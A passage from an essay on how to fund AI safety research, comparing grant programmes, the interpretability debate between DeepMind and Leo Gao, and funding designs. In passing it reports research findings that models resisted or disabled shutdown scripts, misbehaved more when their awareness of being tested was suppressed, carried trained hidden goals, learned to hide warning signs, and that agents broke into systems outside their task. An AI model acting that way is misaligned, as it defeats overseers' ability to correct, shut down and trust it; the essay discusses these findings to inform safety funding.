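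The institute also runs a smaller Challenge Fund, which is closer to directed research. The fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on four security challenges, though it welcomes other ideas, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. Among private funders, the American charity Schmidt Sciences asked in 2026 for research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from the most advanced AI. Its grants last one to three years and can exceed $5 million, according to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*.

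Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest charitable funder in the field. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, estimated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that the foundation paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. According to Granted AI, a commercial listing service, the foundation expected to spend roughly $40 million on a single call for technical safety research. The call named 21 research areas, but the foundation's staff also look for topics themselves. They approach people about work they consider neglected, according to *Coefficient Giving* by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

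None of this money is undirected by the definition used here, because every programme requires a connection to risks from AI. Much of it is use-inspired, and some of it leaves the choice of topic very open, but it leaves less room to change topic later. Mario Capecchi spent his NIH grant on the project the reviewers disliked. A scientist who did the same with an Alignment Project grant would have trouble with the milestone reports.

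A safety funder could still support undirected research. It would pay scientists to study whatever interests them about how AI systems work, even if they have no use in mind, and hope that some of the results are useful for safety.

### A dispute over what interpretability is for

Interpretability researchers have been debating almost the same choice. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, explains that it had turned to problems with measurable practical results. Each project now needs a *proxy task*, a test on current models that stands in for a real safety problem. In one task, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it.

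*Sparse autoencoders* had disappointed the team, which had spent much of 2024 improving them. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each item will match a concept people understand. The team made the descriptions more accurate without learning how accurate they needed to be. On practical tasks, the autoencoders did poorly at removing knowledge from a model and at classifying unfamiliar data. They were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but the team concluded that they didn't justify the effort the field was putting into them.

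The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and cares especially about the possibility that very capable AI arrives in two to five years. It also thinks research with regular feedback makes faster progress even when the deadline is distant. Its researchers may still follow their curiosity, but only for a fixed period, ideally two weeks. They then have to show that their findings help with some task or move on, with at most one extension.

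The same month, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal of understanding networks fully. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives two reasons. First, a model's behaviour often fits several explanations, and seeing the mechanism can show which is right. Second, future AI will probably differ a great deal from today's, so a safeguard that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning.

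Gao argues that ambitious research has good feedback too. Researchers can test an explanation by disabling every part of the network that the explanation leaves out and checking whether the behaviour remains. In 2022, researchers used more than 1,500 channels (over two dozen components of 64 channels each) to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

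That is real progress, but the group achieved it in networks it had trained specially to be easy to understand. Gao hopes the next stage will produce an interpretable version of GPT-1, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2018. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can devise.

One commenter on Gao's essay doubted that anyone could fully answer even one question about a large network, because something elsewhere in the network might always invalidate the answer. The commenter still wanted some people to do ambitious work because it seemed more likely to carry over to very different AI. Another commenter thought practical methods would stop working sooner, because if a developer uses a warning sign in training, the model may learn to hide the sign instead of behaving better. Understanding the cause would give the developer a better chance of correcting it.

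A later critique, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that judging interpretability against simpler methods favors work that outperforms them, whether or not it explains anything. The worry is fair, but the DeepMind team also accepts making a correct prediction about a model as a proxy task, which rewards understanding directly.

The best example of useful interpretability, Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, supports both sides. Suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested raised the measured rate of misbehaviour from zero to about 8 per cent. The researchers found the pattern to suppress by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, which supports DeepMind's preference for simple methods. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the five-person team behind the audit mostly follows its curiosity until it understands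 what is happening, and uses practical tests at the end.

The two sides mainly disagree about how much research should be undirected. The DeepMind team agrees that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration and that some researchers should pursue it. But it expects researchers to do too much of this work because they enjoy it. It also says it can't easily tell whether too many people are pursuing complete reverse-engineering.

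The right proportion depends partly on when the emergency comes. Suppose practical work takes 2 years to become useful and ambitious work takes 10. By the option formula, ambitious work would need to be about 1.5 times as useful as practical work to make up for the extra eight years if the yearly chance of an emergency is 2 per cent, and about 7.5 times as useful if the chance is 20 per cent. Both lags are invented, and any claim that ambitious work is useful enough in either case is conjecture.

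### Work that companies would do anyway

AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products safer, because a model that misbehaves drives away customers and invites lawsuits and regulation. A charity that pays for the same research may only save the companies money. If a company would soon have done 80 per cent of a $1 million project itself, the charity has added about $200,000 worth of research. This objection has been stronger since July 2026, because the break-in at Hugging Face gave companies more reason to spend on safety.

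In a more pessimistic version, safety effort works like a thermostat. Visible failures make companies and governments do more, so research that prevents those failures also reduces the pressure to act. In the long run, total effort may be about the same as it would have been without the charity's money.

Evidence from medicine suggests that outside funding can increase companies' own research effort instead of replacing it. In the study of NIH windfalls, extra public money led private companies to produce more patents. But much of that research was far from a finished product, unlike training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. Outside money probably replaces company effort most often when the work is close to a product, so the objection is partly an argument for an undirected share. For AI this is still conjecture. The leading companies already employ people on interpretability, including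 the ambitious kind, which is more than one would expect from Nelson's theory.

The idea that safety effort falls when warnings stop is also conjecture, since nobody has measured the effect. That idea would be a poor reason to let small failures continue, because a funder can't be sure the next one will be small.

The Challenge Fund asks for research that "would not otherwise occur." The condition is sensible, but applicants can't know what companies are planning in private. A funder could ask the companies directly, though a company that wants free research has a reason to deny that it was planning to do the work itself.

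### Whether funders can stop

Some people argue for funding safety research of doubtful value because it is easier to stop a programme than to start one. Critics reply that programmes are hard to stop once people's salaries depend on them, especially if only those people can judge whether the work is succeeding. Undirected research is particularly open to this criticism because it has no agreed milestones that would show it was failing.

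Funders sometimes stop abruptly, as the NIH did with its antiviral centres. On 7 February 2026 Coefficient Giving closed a call for research on using AI to improve forecasting, and 18 days later it announced that it was winding down the whole Forecasting Fund. In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving warned applicants to expect fewer grants than it had planned. UK AISI had intended to reopen the Alignment Project in summer 2026, but it later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme that year was unlikely.

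These cases show that stopping a programme is possible, but not how many others continue for too long. Restarting a programme after its staff have left is also expensive, and the simple argument from option value leaves out this cost of stopping.

The DeepMind team's decision on sparse autoencoders is more encouraging. Its members had invested heavily in the tool but cut back after testing it on practical tasks. They say that without those tests, they would have struggled to conclude with any confidence that they should cut back. They could also move to other projects without losing their jobs. This is only one case, but it suggests that researchers will more readily abandon a topic if their pay doesn't depend on it.

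### Whether the research speeds up AI

A commenter on the DeepMind essay pointed out that curiosity drove much of the progress in AI, so encouraging more curiosity could make the danger worse. Another replied that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that the field put this aside when it turned to larger networks and higher scores. The second commenter admitted that it is easy to fit such a history to a theory after the fact.

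One of the Alignment Project's own grants shows how hard it is to separate safety from capability. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying an *optimiser*, the procedure that adjusts a network during training. Current optimisers make it hard to predict which of many possible solutions the network will settle on. Theirs follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer solutions. The project will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance, which would help developers build more powerful models as well as safer ones.

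Directed safety research has the same problem, as RLHF showed. Undirected research is harder to screen for dangerous uses because its uses can't be known in advance, but companies may take longer to exploit it. Nobody knows which effect is larger. A funder could ask researchers to discuss risky results with it before publishing them.

### What the option would need before anyone could use it

To use a published method in an AI emergency, people would also need access to the model that failed, enough computing power to study it, and a developer willing to adopt the method.

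Even researchers at a leading company can lack access to the models they want to study. A DeepMind team investigated why Google's Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down during a task. They found that conflicting instructions had confused the model, and that it always complied once the prompt specified that shutdown took priority. Researchers at another organisation then found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The DeepMind team couldn't properly investigate those models because OpenAI doesn't release them.

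University researchers usually have less access than that. The institute says its own staff have priority access to leading models. The Alignment Project can give university researchers cloud computing and credits for querying commercial models, but queries don't reveal a model's internal activity. Researchers can examine the internals of openly released models instead. The August 2026 study gives some evidence that methods carry over to larger models, although a leading company's newest model may differ in more than size.

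Computing power is limited too. DIGIT reported that the Alignment Project was offering up to £5 million in cloud credits, or about £83,000 for each of the 60 projects if divided evenly. The outside investigators of the July break-in used several times as much in a single short investigation. A funder who expects grantees to help in an emergency might therefore keep some credits in reserve.

Developers also have to be willing to use the method. The DeepMind team warns that every extra complication makes a technique harder to run on an advanced model, and that people won't use one that is too complicated. The team also sees no sign that networks designed to be easy to understand will become cheap enough for the most advanced models. Gao expects that researchers can extend the OpenAI group's techniques to existing networks, but nobody has yet shown this for a large one.

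The delays to American COVID-19 tests and to penicillin are evidence from other fields that these practical conditions matter. Similar preparations might work for AI, but this is conjecture. Even so, agreements that let outside researchers study a failed model in a secure place would probably be cheap compared with the research.

### Four ways to give the money

Funders can leave different things open when they design a programme. The table compares four designs and gives the basis for each judgement.

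| Design | What it leaves open | What the funder fixes in advance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | The topic, until the award | The plan, once the funder accepts it | Evidence from Air Force contracts; conjecture for AI |
| Long grant to a person | The topic, throughout the grant | Who receives the money | Evidence from biomedical research; conjecture for AI |
| Named problem | The method, and sometimes uses elsewhere | The problem | Evidence from NIH spending on named diseases; conjecture for AI |
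| Prize | The method and who succeeds | The definition of success | Conjecture |

Funding named problems seems best for faults somebody has already noticed, such as agents that try to break into systems outside their task. It helps least with unforeseen failures, because a funder can't name them in advance. An open call can bring in ideas the funder hasn't thought of, but milestone payments make it harder for the winners to change direction when something unexpected happens.

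A prize might suit Gao's strictest tests, since every current technique scores zero on them. A funder could offer money to the first team that fully explains even a small model, and would spend little unless a team succeeded. But competitors would have to pay their own expenses first, which favours companies, and a team might find a way to pass the test without understanding the model.

Long grants to people, like HHMI's five-year appointments, keep the most choices open. Each grant can fund a series of short projects, so a five-year term can still suit funders who expect dangerous AI within two years. One risk is choosing the wrong people, and the pivot penalty limits how far even good researchers can usefully move from their earlier work.

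None of the programmes described here guarantees a researcher five years of funding. If a researcher costs £200,000 a year, the Alignment Project's £27 million would have supported 27 people for that long, instead of 60 projects. The institute would have started with fewer ideas under way, but the researchers could have changed their plans as AI changed, and they would still have been in the field several years later.
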